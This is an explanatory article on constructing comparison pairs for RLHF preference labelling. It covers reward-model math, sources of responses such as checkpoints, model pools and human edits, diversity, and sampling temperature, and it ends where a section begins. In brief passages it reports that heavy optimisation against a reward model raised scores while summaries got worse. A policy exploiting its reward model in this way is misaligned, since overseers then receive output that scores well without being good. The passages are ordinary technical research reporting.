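# Constructing response pairs for human preference labelling from intermediate model checkpoints

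## What a preference pair is and where it enters training

A preference pair, or comparison pair, is two responses to the same prompt that a person compares to judge which is better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these judgements, sometimes millions, and train their models on them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it exists because people can recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

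The two responses usually come from the model in training or from closely related models. Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points, and each checkpoint responds a little differently from the one before. Whoever builds the pairs chooses which checkpoints generate the responses and which two responses the person sees. Those choices determine what the model can learn from the person's preference.

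### One prompt through the loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the training loop in a form that much later work follows. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one example, the prompt is a post from a 20-year-old who wants tips for a first date at the beach the next day.

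The loop starts from a supervised model, which is a pretrained language model that the researchers have fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Given the post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary. A model that assigns probabilities in this way is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Sampling twice from these probabilities gives two summaries. Suppose one mentions the beach and asks what to bring, while the other leaves out the request for tips. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and prefers the first. The post, the two summaries and the labeller's choice form one record of training data.

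The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by adding a layer with a single output to the supervised model, and trained it to give the higher number to the summary that the labeller preferred. The reward model then scores summaries during policy training, at a scale that would be impractical for human labellers. Policy training ran for a million episodes, each with one summary and one score, while the dataset that the team released holds 64,832 comparisons.

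In policy training the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy's probabilities towards summaries that score well. The quantity that the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and π₀ the supervised model it started from. The logarithm is large when the policy assigns high probability to a response that the supervised model would almost never produce, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from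 collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data.

The outcome is a new checkpoint. The team can now generate summaries with it, send new pairs to the labellers, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far and repeat the process.

Real projects follow the loop less regularly than the diagram shows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the loop from summaries to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. They note that the labelling and training steps can repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the loop much more often,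 training new reward models and policies roughly every week. Their prompts were whole conversations, and the labeller chose between two replies at each turn. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the developers did without PPO for several rounds. Instead, they sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score and fine-tuned the policy on it. In all four projects, a person compares responses that a model has already written, and all later training depends on those comparisons.

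### From labels to a reward

To turn choices into numbers one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a true reward r, which nobody observes, and that the chance of a labeller preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

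The function σ turns any quality gap, r(A) − r(B), into a probability between 0 and 1 that the labeller prefers A. At a gap of 0, the labeller is equally likely to choose either response. At a gap of 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, so out of 100 labels on such a pair we should expect about 73 for A and 27 for B. The 27 labels for B need not be careless, since under this model some disagreement is expected when the gap is modest.

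The reward scale has no natural zero. Add 5 to the reward of both responses and the formula returns the same probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version: adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that maximises reward under the KL penalty. A label therefore carries information about how two responses to one prompt differ, and none about whether either is good. As Lambert points out, every response in a comparison can be wrong, or every one right, and a model can still learn from which is better. (Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both fix the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written texts average 0.)

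The assumption also requires one r for everybody, which is more questionable. If labellers have lasting differences of taste, no single score per response can describe them all. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. Most of what they had learned therefore carried over to other people, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, which probably made them more alike than the general public.

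Fitting the reward model is then a matter of making the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the training procedure computes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

with the reward model's own scores in place of the unknown true rewards, and adjusts the model to bring the average down. If the model already scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same amount, the loss is 1.31. *Llama 2* adds a refinement for graded labels, which record how strongly the labeller prefers the chosen response: its loss subtracts a margin from the difference in scores, with a larger margin where the labeller saw a larger difference, so that the model has to place those two responses further apart.

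Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same pairs can train the policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces each score r in the loss above with β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π is the policy being trained and π₀ is its starting point. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

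### Where people still do the labelling

By 2026 automatic checks and AI judges had taken over much of this work, since a program can verify the answer to a mathematics problem and a language model can compare two essays. Human labels are now used mainly for chat and general helpfulness, often to train the judge. NVIDIA's reports show this most clearly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of two responses before scoring them. It was trained on HelpSteer3 (a public set of some 40,000 human-labelled pairs), a selection of votes by users of the comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists 82,000 pairs for its reward model, of which about 50,000 come from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor HelpSteer2, and much of the rest is machine-made. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the Nano data instead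 of gathering new labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) mentions "newly collected preference data" for the model that teaches chat behaviour, which could mean human labels, machine labels or both. Less is known about other developers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify and that GLM-5 applies written criteria to chat and role-play data, but it adds that developers often document such practices only in part. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. Some leading developers therefore still use human pairs, but how many new ones anybody collects is not public.

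### The choices behind a pair

Other people make most of the decisions about a pair before a labeller sees it, including which models to use and what sampling temperature to set. One checkpoint can write both responses, two checkpoints can write one each, or a human text can replace either response. For their first reward model, Stiennon and colleagues used 5,386 pairs in which both summaries came from one supervised model, and 5,404 that compared a summary from that model with the human original. The temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, a checkpoint gives the same response every time, so two draws from it cannot form a pair.

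Developers must also choose how many candidate responses to sample for each prompt. Two are enough for a comparison, but Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine. With more than two, developers must either pick which two to show or pay for labels on every combination. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe common practice as labelling either a single pair per prompt or all of them. They propose drawing a larger pool and sending labellers only the pairs expected to be most informative. Because each round of training changes what the policy writes, developers must also decide when to replace old pairs with new ones.

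In *Llama 2*, labellers wrote a prompt and chose between two responses sampled from two different model variants at varying temperatures. Meta collected the labels in weekly batches and finished with more than 1.4 million comparisons.

Few projects can afford that. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of labeller hours. They trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels would therefore raise accuracy by only a little over three points. Generating an additional response, by contrast, takes only some computing time, which is why Han and colleagues argue for generating many responses and being selective about which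 ones to label.

The reward model learns only from responses that somebody sampled, so its scores for any others are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a strong KL penalty to keep some close to the supervised model and letting others drift far from it. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the human originals. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it had seen, which came from a relatively narrow range of summaries. Better-chosen pairs would address only the limits of the comparison data, and the experiment does not separate their effect from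 that of limited capacity.

Accuracy on the pairs already collected is therefore an incomplete test of whether they were the right pairs. Han and colleagues judge a selection of pairs by the final policy's expected true reward, minus the KL penalty. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to the most common practice, which is to draw both responses from the current policy. It shows that fitting a reward to such pairs does not, in general, move the policy in the direction that would raise its true reward fastest. The paper proposes a different sampling method and reports savings of over 40% in labelling and computation in one of its two settings. However, those experiments used a reward model in place of human labellers, so the saving in human labels is still a prediction.

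## Choosing which models and checkpoints write the two responses

The simplest way to make a pair is to sample twice from one checkpoint. Every alternative replaces one of those samples with the best of several samples, or with a response from an earlier or later checkpoint, a model of a different size or training recipe, or a person. The replacement changes the expected quality gap between the two responses and how much they differ in content, style and kinds of mistake.

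### How the source affects the quality gap

A same-policy pair also has a quality gap, and its size depends on how much the checkpoint's responses vary. If the true rewards of a checkpoint's responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, two independent draws differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. When the checkpoint's responses are nearly all alike, s is small and most of its pairs are near ties.

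Now let the second response come from a better checkpoint, whose average reward on the prompt is higher by d and whose spread is the same. The difference between the two rewards follows a bell curve centred on d with variance 2s², which gives these averages:

| Advantage of the better checkpoint (d) | Average size of the quality gap | How often the better checkpoint writes the better response |
|---|---|---|
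| 0 | 1.13s | 50% |
| 0.5s | 1.20s | 64% |
| s | 1.40s | 76% |
| 2s | 2.10s | 92% |

If one model's responses are better than another's by half a standard deviation on average, pairing the two models widens the average quality gap between responses by only 6% compared with drawing both from one model. Successive checkpoints from one training run may well be that close, so pairing them would barely widen the gap. Mixing models widens it a lot only when one model is much better than the other, or when the policy's own responses have become nearly identical.

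Two responses seem likely to differ more in quality when they come from models at different training stages than when they come from models of different sizes. Stiennon and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. Their labellers rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Summaries from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 4.26, and those from one with 6.7 billion averaged 4.41, a difference of 0.15. Training on human feedback raised these averages to 4.86 and 5.25, gains of 0.60 and 0.84. Some of that gain came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to rate longer summaries higher. The models had also been trained to summarise Reddit posts rather than news.

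Best-of-N sampling widens the gap without a second model. The developer draws N responses from one checkpoint and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Under the same bell curve, the best of eight draws averages 1.42s above the checkpoint's mean. It scores higher than a single new draw eight times out of nine, and the average absolute gap between them is 1.55s. These figures are all in terms of the reward model's own scores. If those scores correlate at only 0.5 with true reward, the winner's expected true advantage over the mean falls to 0.71s.

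Best-of-N also stays close to the checkpoint it samples from. Take a response that outscores a fraction F of everything the checkpoint writes. Keeping the best of N multiplies that response's probability by N × F^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives the KL divergence from the original checkpoint:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the supervised model is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. The final small policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained with PPO had a KL divergence of 18.0 from its supervised model. At equal average reward, their labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved much further from the supervised model. Best-of-N sampling therefore gives better responses that the supervised model could still plausibly have written.

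When one response in each pair is a human-written reference, which response labellers usually prefer depends on how good the model is. In the Reddit experiments, labellers preferred a large supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model a tenth of that size, trained on human feedback, 61% of the time. Labellers may therefore stop preferring the reference in most pairs as training continues.

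Some human-written references are poor. For news articles, labellers preferred the first three sentences to the published highlights that served as the human summary. Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labellers preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. In 2023, Meta's developers compared 180 annotator-written answers with samples from a model fine-tuned on such answers. *Llama 2* reports that the samples were, surprisingly, often just as good.

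Editing is a more dependable way to involve people in writing the responses. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then had different labellers compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. The labellers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and more often when the edit lengthened the summary (88.6%) than when it shortened it (76.2%).

The size of the gap is a poor measure of variety. A best-of-N pair can have a wide gap even though both responses come from one model and share its habits. Two models of equal strength have d = 0, but if one tends to ramble and the other invents facts, labels on their responses would teach a reward model about both faults.

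### The pairs behind one reward model

The paper by Stiennon and colleagues includes an unusually complete inventory of the pairs behind each of its reward models. Each row names the two sources and the number of labels. Grouping the rows for the final reward model gives the following:

| Sources of the two summaries | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference and a plain sample from a supervised model | 21,484 | 33.2% |
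| Human reference and a best-of-N sample | 4,470 | 6.9% |
| Human reference and a PPO policy | 2,288 | 3.5% |
| One supervised model, twice | 17,783 | 27.5% |
| One PPO policy, twice | 8,665 | 13.4% |
| One best-of-N policy, twice | 383 | 0.6% |
| Two different policies | 9,636 | 14.9% |
| **Total** | **64,709** | **100%** |

Each combination of model, N and reward model used for best-of-N sampling counts as a separate policy here. Pairs that include a human reference account for 28,242 labels (44%), pairs from the same policy for 26,831 (41%) and pairs from two different policies for 9,636 (15%). The total is 123 short of the 64,832 comparisons the team says it released, too small a difference to affect the shares.

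Of the 9,636 mixed pairs, the largest group (3,309) compares a best-of-N sample with a plain sample from a supervised model, and another 2,485 compare a best-of-N sample with a sample from a PPO policy. In 1,383 pairs, the responses come from supervised models of different sizes, one with 1.3 billion parameters and the other with 6.7 billion. No label compares two different PPO policies. The closest match to a pair of successive checkpoints is a supervised model and the PPO policy trained from it, which accounts for only 811 pairs, a little over 1% of the full dataset. The dataset is one of the largest public records of human comparisons, but it provides very little evidence about pairing a policy with its own next version.

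The first reward model's data was split almost evenly between reference pairs and same-policy pairs, but 10,099 of the 17,564 labels added for the final reward model were on same-policy pairs. Of these, 8,293 came from two PPO policies, with KL divergences of 9.4 and 19.0 from the supervised model. The old pairs stayed in the training data, and in the final dataset 58% of the labels involved a plain sample from one of the first two supervised models, both of which the team had replaced by then.

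The researchers say they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose "what seemed best at the time in the spirit of exploratory research". They think a simpler and more systematic approach would probably give the same results, so this mixture shouldn't be treated as a recipe.

Most batches included some comparisons between the supervised baseline and the human references, so that the team could check whether labellers' standards were drifting. Neither source changed, so a change in how often labellers preferred the references would have meant that the labellers had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. Comparisons between a fixed pair of sources can therefore be worth including to detect drift, even when the reward model has little left to learn from them.

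### What model developers did next

Later developers chose their sources more deliberately, and most mixed several. For *Llama 2*, Meta used two model variants and varied temperatures "to maximize the diversity". It also preferred two-way comparisons because they let it collect a wider range of prompts.

Pairing responses from two variants by the same developer may give less variety than expected, because models trained on the same text probably write alike. During this project, Meta sampled and selected responses for fine-tuning only from its largest chat model, and trained the smaller models on them too.

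Alibaba's team gave a different reason when it built the first Qwen chat models in 2023. It generated responses with Qwen models of several sizes and with several sampling strategies because, it said, diverse responses make the annotators' job easier and improve the reward model. When one response is plainly better, a person can choose it faster and with less doubt, but diverse responses can also be equally good. Annotators scored the responses, and the team formed pairs from the scores.

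For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta still used two different models per prompt but made the differences between them more deliberate. After each training round, it collected responses for annotation from several models, which could differ in training data and alignment recipe. One might be stronger at code, for example, and another at something else. Meta said it wanted a range of strengths and more diverse data. For such a pair, d depends on the prompt, because the model that is stronger at code has the advantage on programming questions but may lose it on a request for a poem.

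Annotators could then improve the response they had chosen, either by rewriting it themselves or by prompting the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore yielded three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected. The edited response may be better than any the available models would produce through sampling alone.

Meta used a separate procedure for questions about images. It drew the two responses from a pool of its best recent models, each with different characteristics, and refreshed the pool every week. Annotators could correct mistakes in the chosen response. The team also made artificial pairs by having a language model insert small errors, such as a changed object or a wrong number, into good answers. The rejected response in these pairs is worse by construction, so they need no human label, but they expose the reward model only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert.

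All three projects show only what developers did in practice. Meta and Alibaba explain why they mixed sources, but an explanation is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, in which labellers judge equal numbers of same-policy and mixed pairs and the resulting reward models are compared. Chat models built on mixed pairs turned out well, so mixing is workable, but they might have turned out equally well without it.

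### Pairs from other developers' models

People use a public dataset to train many models, so there is no single current policy to sample from. NVIDIA's datasets show how the choice of response models changed. For *HelpSteer* (2023), one in-house model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States rated each response on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. The finished dataset had 37,120 rated responses.

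NVIDIA built the HelpSteer3 pairs from the responses of 17 models, with two different models answering each prompt (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The models ranged from Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to NVIDIA's Nemotron 4, with 340 billion. NVIDIA chose models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences permitted commercial use of their output. Wang and colleagues criticise early public datasets for using a few models that are weak by present standards. A comparison between two weak answers can still show which is better, but it is little help in choosing between the answers a strong model might give.

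Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Because the average score is close to zero, the standard deviation roughly measures how far apart annotators typically judged the two responses to be. It was 2.04 for general prompts and 1.70 for prompts in languages other than English. Scores for general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around −2 and +2, so one response was usually "better", while scores for multilingual prompts clustered around zero.

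The same pool of 17 models supplied all these responses, so the pool alone cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The multilingual annotators, who were managed by a different company, may have been more cautious. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and weak and strong models write similar responses to easy prompts. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, a developer who wants wider gaps has to choose harder prompts as well as more varied models.

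Reward models trained on this dataset scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, both about ten percentage points higher than the best earlier reward models. The choice of response models may have contributed, but so may the specialist annotators, the harder prompts and the larger number of pairs, all of which set the dataset apart from its predecessor.

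*TaP* (2025) extends the pooling idea in an automated pipeline, which provides no evidence about human labellers. It has 65 models, from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, answer every prompt. That makes 2,080 possible pairs per prompt, far too many to label. To reduce the number while preserving variety, the pipeline converts each response into a vector of numbers representing its content, groups the vectors into five clusters and keeps one response from each. It keeps the response nearest the cluster's centre, except in the cluster that contains GPT-4's response, where it keeps GPT-4's so that every prompt has at least one strong answer.

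### Do different models give different answers?

Pooling adds variety only if the models in the pool differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in the values their responses express in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, no pair will contain it, and collecting more labels won't show that anyone wanted it.

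The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared responses that leaned towards opposite values. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that sociologists use to describe differences between societies. These are traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, versus "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The survey company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose their favourite responses to 20 of the prompts, and preferences varied widely within every country.

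The team then put the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the responses fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When the team sampled four responses from a single model, a traditional one appeared in only 15% of the sets on average, and a survival-oriented one in 30%. (An AI judge classified the responses. On examples that people had already classified, it was right 80% to 91% of the time.)

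The researchers got more varied responses by asking one model to write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." On average, a traditional response then appeared in 60% of the sets and a survival-oriented one in 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely. In independent sampling, the model writes each response without seeing the others and tends to repeat its usual answer.

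To find out whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took the prompts of PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that often touch on values, and built three versions of it:

- In one version, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote all the responses to a prompt independently.
- Another kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models.
- In the last, the same Llama model wrote the responses together, under an instruction to make them diverse.

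An AI judge based on GPT-4o then picked the response in each pair that better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods, including DPO. The same judge compared each steered model with the original.

With independently sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals at rates close to chance, whether the responses came from one model or from 21. When one model was instructed to write the responses together, the win rates rose to between about 70% and 90%.

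This experiment tests where responses should come from, since the prompts and the judge stayed the same while the source changed. The judge matched human classifications on 85.8% of a set of test comparisons for the traditional–secular contrast and on 78.3% for the other, so the exact win rates deserve some caution. However, its errors affect all three versions and could hardly produce so large a difference between them. A more serious limit is that the experiment is about values, where commercial models resemble each other closely. Two models may differ much more in whether their code runs or their facts are right, and pooling could work well there. The training experiment also used no human labellers.

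The researchers then used the new method to collect human labels for their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among four responses. The model had written three of them together to be diverse, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary answer. The dataset shows that the method works at scale with human annotators, but the evidence that it beats independent sampling still comes from the AI judge.

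A single score per response cannot capture this kind of variety. If half the labellers strongly prefer the religious reply and half the secular one, their pooled labels cancel out. To learn more from such pairs, a developer has to know who gave which label, or collect several labels per pair and look at how they split. Community Alignment supports both, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator and at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts.

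### One policy or several

The best argument for same-policy pairs is that PPO uses the reward model only on the current policy's responses, so pairs of such responses train the ability that matters most. *Llama 2* accepts this premise and describes the reward model's purpose as learning what people prefer among responses from Meta's own chat model, rather than among responses in general.

With a same-policy pair, a reward model also can't predict the label from which model wrote each response. In a mixed pair whose better model has an advantage of one standard deviation, always choosing that model's response would be right 76% of the time, so a reward model can score well by learning to recognise which model wrote it. When both responses come from one checkpoint at the same settings, the reward model has to learn from other differences in the text.

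Pairs sampled from the same policy can be hard to judge. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed least when comparing two high-temperature samples from one PPO policy. The reward model also cannot learn from these pairs about anything the policy does not write. If every response to a legal question opens with a page of disclaimers, labellers will favour the shorter disclaimer, and their labels will not show how much they would have liked an answer with none. A response from another model or a human edit can show labellers such an answer.

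The two arguments partly apply to different stages of training. Early on, a supervised model's responses vary a lot, so pairs from the same policy differ enough to be useful. Later, the policy's responses converge and those from other sources become more useful, but this is also when training the reward model on the policy's own responses matters most. Drawing from several recent variants of one model family, as Meta did for Llama 3, is a reasonable compromise because the responses resemble the current policy's without being near copies. A developer who also wants to prevent labels from reflecting which model wrote a response could have each variant write both responses for some prompts.

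In *Llama 2*, Meta found no sign that outside preference data made its reward models worse. While its own labels were still coming in, Meta began training the reward models on about 1.5 million public comparisons. Most were unrelated to its chat model, and more than a million came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta kept this data in the mixture, hoping that the extra breadth would make the reward models harder for the policy to exploit.

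The result is reassuring, but it comes without figures, and Meta had almost as many comparisons of its own as public ones. A team with only 10,000 labels faces a different choice, because each label it uses on outside responses is one fewer for responses from its own policy. A useful experiment for that team would keep the prompts, labellers and number of labels fixed, vary only the source of the responses, and have people judge the final policies. The closest existing experiments, by Zhang and colleagues on values and by Feng and colleagues on sampling from altered versions of the current policy, both used a model instead of human labellers.

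## Setting the sampling temperature

A model generates a response one token at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. The temperature sets how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. When both responses in a pair come from the same policy, temperature is the main control over how much they differ.

### From one token to a whole response

Before each draw, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, after dividing each one by the temperature T:

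P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 | Chance that two draws coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 1.3 | 59.6% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 45% |

The last column is the probability that two independent draws give the same token, calculated by summing the squared probabilities of the three tokens. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and so does the probability that the two draws match.

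At most steps of a real response, one token is nearly certain, such as the end of a word or of a stock phrase, and only a few steps are as open as the one above. If every step were that open, the first ten tokens of two responses would match only 7% of the time, even at T = 0.5. Suppose instead that a response has five such open steps, and that an early choice doesn't affect the later ones. Two responses are then identical 26% of the time at T = 0.5, 3% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 1.3. They differ in at most one of the five choices 67%, 20% and 13% of the time, respectively. At T = 0.5, most pairs are therefore identical or nearly so, which leaves a labeller little difference to judge.

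High temperatures cause a different problem by making bad tokens more likely. Suppose that at each of 500 steps the model can write a sound token or a bad one, with odds of 999 to 1 at T = 1. The chance of at least one bad token in the response is then 39%. Temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 1.3 they fall to about 203 to 1 and the chance of at least one bad token rises to 91%. At T = 0.5 the chance is 0.05%. A bad token can also make the later text worse, since the model continues from what it has already written. When both responses contain bad tokens, the labeller will often choose the one that reads less oddly, so the label is weak evidence of which gave the better advice.

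Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes many of these slips. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. With p = 0.9, it removes the bad token in the 500-step example at all three temperatures. In the three-token example, the top two tokens add up to 91% at T = 1, so the third is removed, but at T = 1.3 they add up to 87%, so the third stays. This assumes that the temperature is applied before the cut, as it usually is. Because the temperature affects which tokens top-p removes, T and p need to be chosen together.

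With top-p in place, a developer can use a higher temperature. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a small model on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets with p = 0.9 and 20 random seeds per temperature. The average score was worst at T = 0.5 and best at around 1.5, and results became less stable at 2.0. However, the score measured how many short strings of characters the continuation shared with the original sonnet, which is very different from measuring what a labeller would prefer.

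### The best response and the best pair

The best temperature for a single response can be too low to produce a pair, since sampling the same checkpoint twice at T = 0 gives identical responses. Stiennon and colleagues varied the temperature and p for their summarisation models and found that very low temperatures beat both moderate temperatures and top-p sampling. They used T = 0 for every model in their final human evaluations. This may not carry over to open-ended chat, because a short summary of a given post needs little variety. For best-of-N sampling, where identical responses would be useless, they used T = 0.7.

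The result may also depend on how the model was trained. On the same kind of Reddit summaries, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DPO model's win rate rose at lower temperatures, while a PPO model's fell. The paper says this is likely because the PPO model was trained at a temperature of 1. The win rates compare competing methods, so the PPO model's rate may have fallen because the other methods' summaries improved, even if its own didn't get worse.

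Training at a temperature of 1 is also a reason to label responses sampled near that temperature, because the reward model will have to score responses like these.

*Llama 2* reports that the best temperature for best-of-N sampling changed after RLHF. Meta's developers drew up to 100 responses per prompt at several temperatures, from both a supervised chat model and one trained with RLHF, and recorded the highest reward-model score. For the RLHF model, the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when they drew between 10 and 100 responses. They concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

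This result is about the best of many responses and doesn't give a temperature for labelling. Under the bell curve used earlier for rewards, the best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. With 100 draws, a higher temperature improves the best response on average as long as the mean falls by less than 2.51 times the increase in the standard deviation. The poor responses don't matter because nobody uses them. In an ordinary comparison pair, the labeller reads both draws even if one is poor, so the best temperature for labelling is probably lower.

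### Preference training narrows the choice

A simple explanation for the shift in *Llama 2* is that training widens the gaps between logits. If training multiplied every gap by 1.3, sampling at T = 1.3 would restore the original probabilities.

Real training affects some prompts more than others. Meta's developers gave successive models ten creative prompts and ten factual ones, sampled 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much the responses overlapped. On creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, raising the temperature still added variety after RLHF, much as it had for the supervised model. On factual prompts, it added less and less as training went on, and the model came to give the same answer each time. This can happen because, under the formula, a token whose logit is 10 below the top token's has odds of about 1 in 22,000 at T = 1 and still only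 1 in 790 at T = 1.5. Identical answers are a problem when the answer is wrong, because no moderate temperature is then likely to produce a pair that contains the right one.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the loss of variety across a wider range of tasks. Their measure, the branching factor, is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

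B = e^(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's responses, a standard measure of how unpredictable they are, and N is their length in tokens. If a model always chose among four equally likely tokens, B would be 4. The researchers compared pretrained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with their chat versions on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories, estimating B from 50 samples at T = 1 and p = 0.9.

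The chat versions had a branching factor two to five times lower overall than the pretrained models. At the start of a response it was up to ten times lower, for example 1.2 against 12. If those values held for ten tokens, the pretrained model would have the equivalent of 62 billion equally likely openings and the chat model about six. Because chat training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from preference training.

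The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both pretrained and chat models. Much of the narrowing in chat models seems to come from their opening words. When Yang and colleagues gave a pretrained model a short opening in the style of a chat model, its branching factor dropped quickly too, while unexpected text inserted part-way through could raise it again. If a chat model nearly always opens in the same way, varying the opening may make the two responses in a pair differ more than raising the temperature throughout would. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results from negatively correlated sampling.

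Other tests gave similar results. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites work by West and Potts in which pretrained models did better than their aligned versions at producing random numbers and at games that reward unpredictable play. The aligned models kept returning to particular answers. So a temperature that gave usefully different pairs at the start of a project may give near-duplicates a few checkpoints later.

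### What happens when the temperature of the pairs changes

Two experiments varied the temperature used to make training pairs and then tested the resulting model. Neither used human labels.

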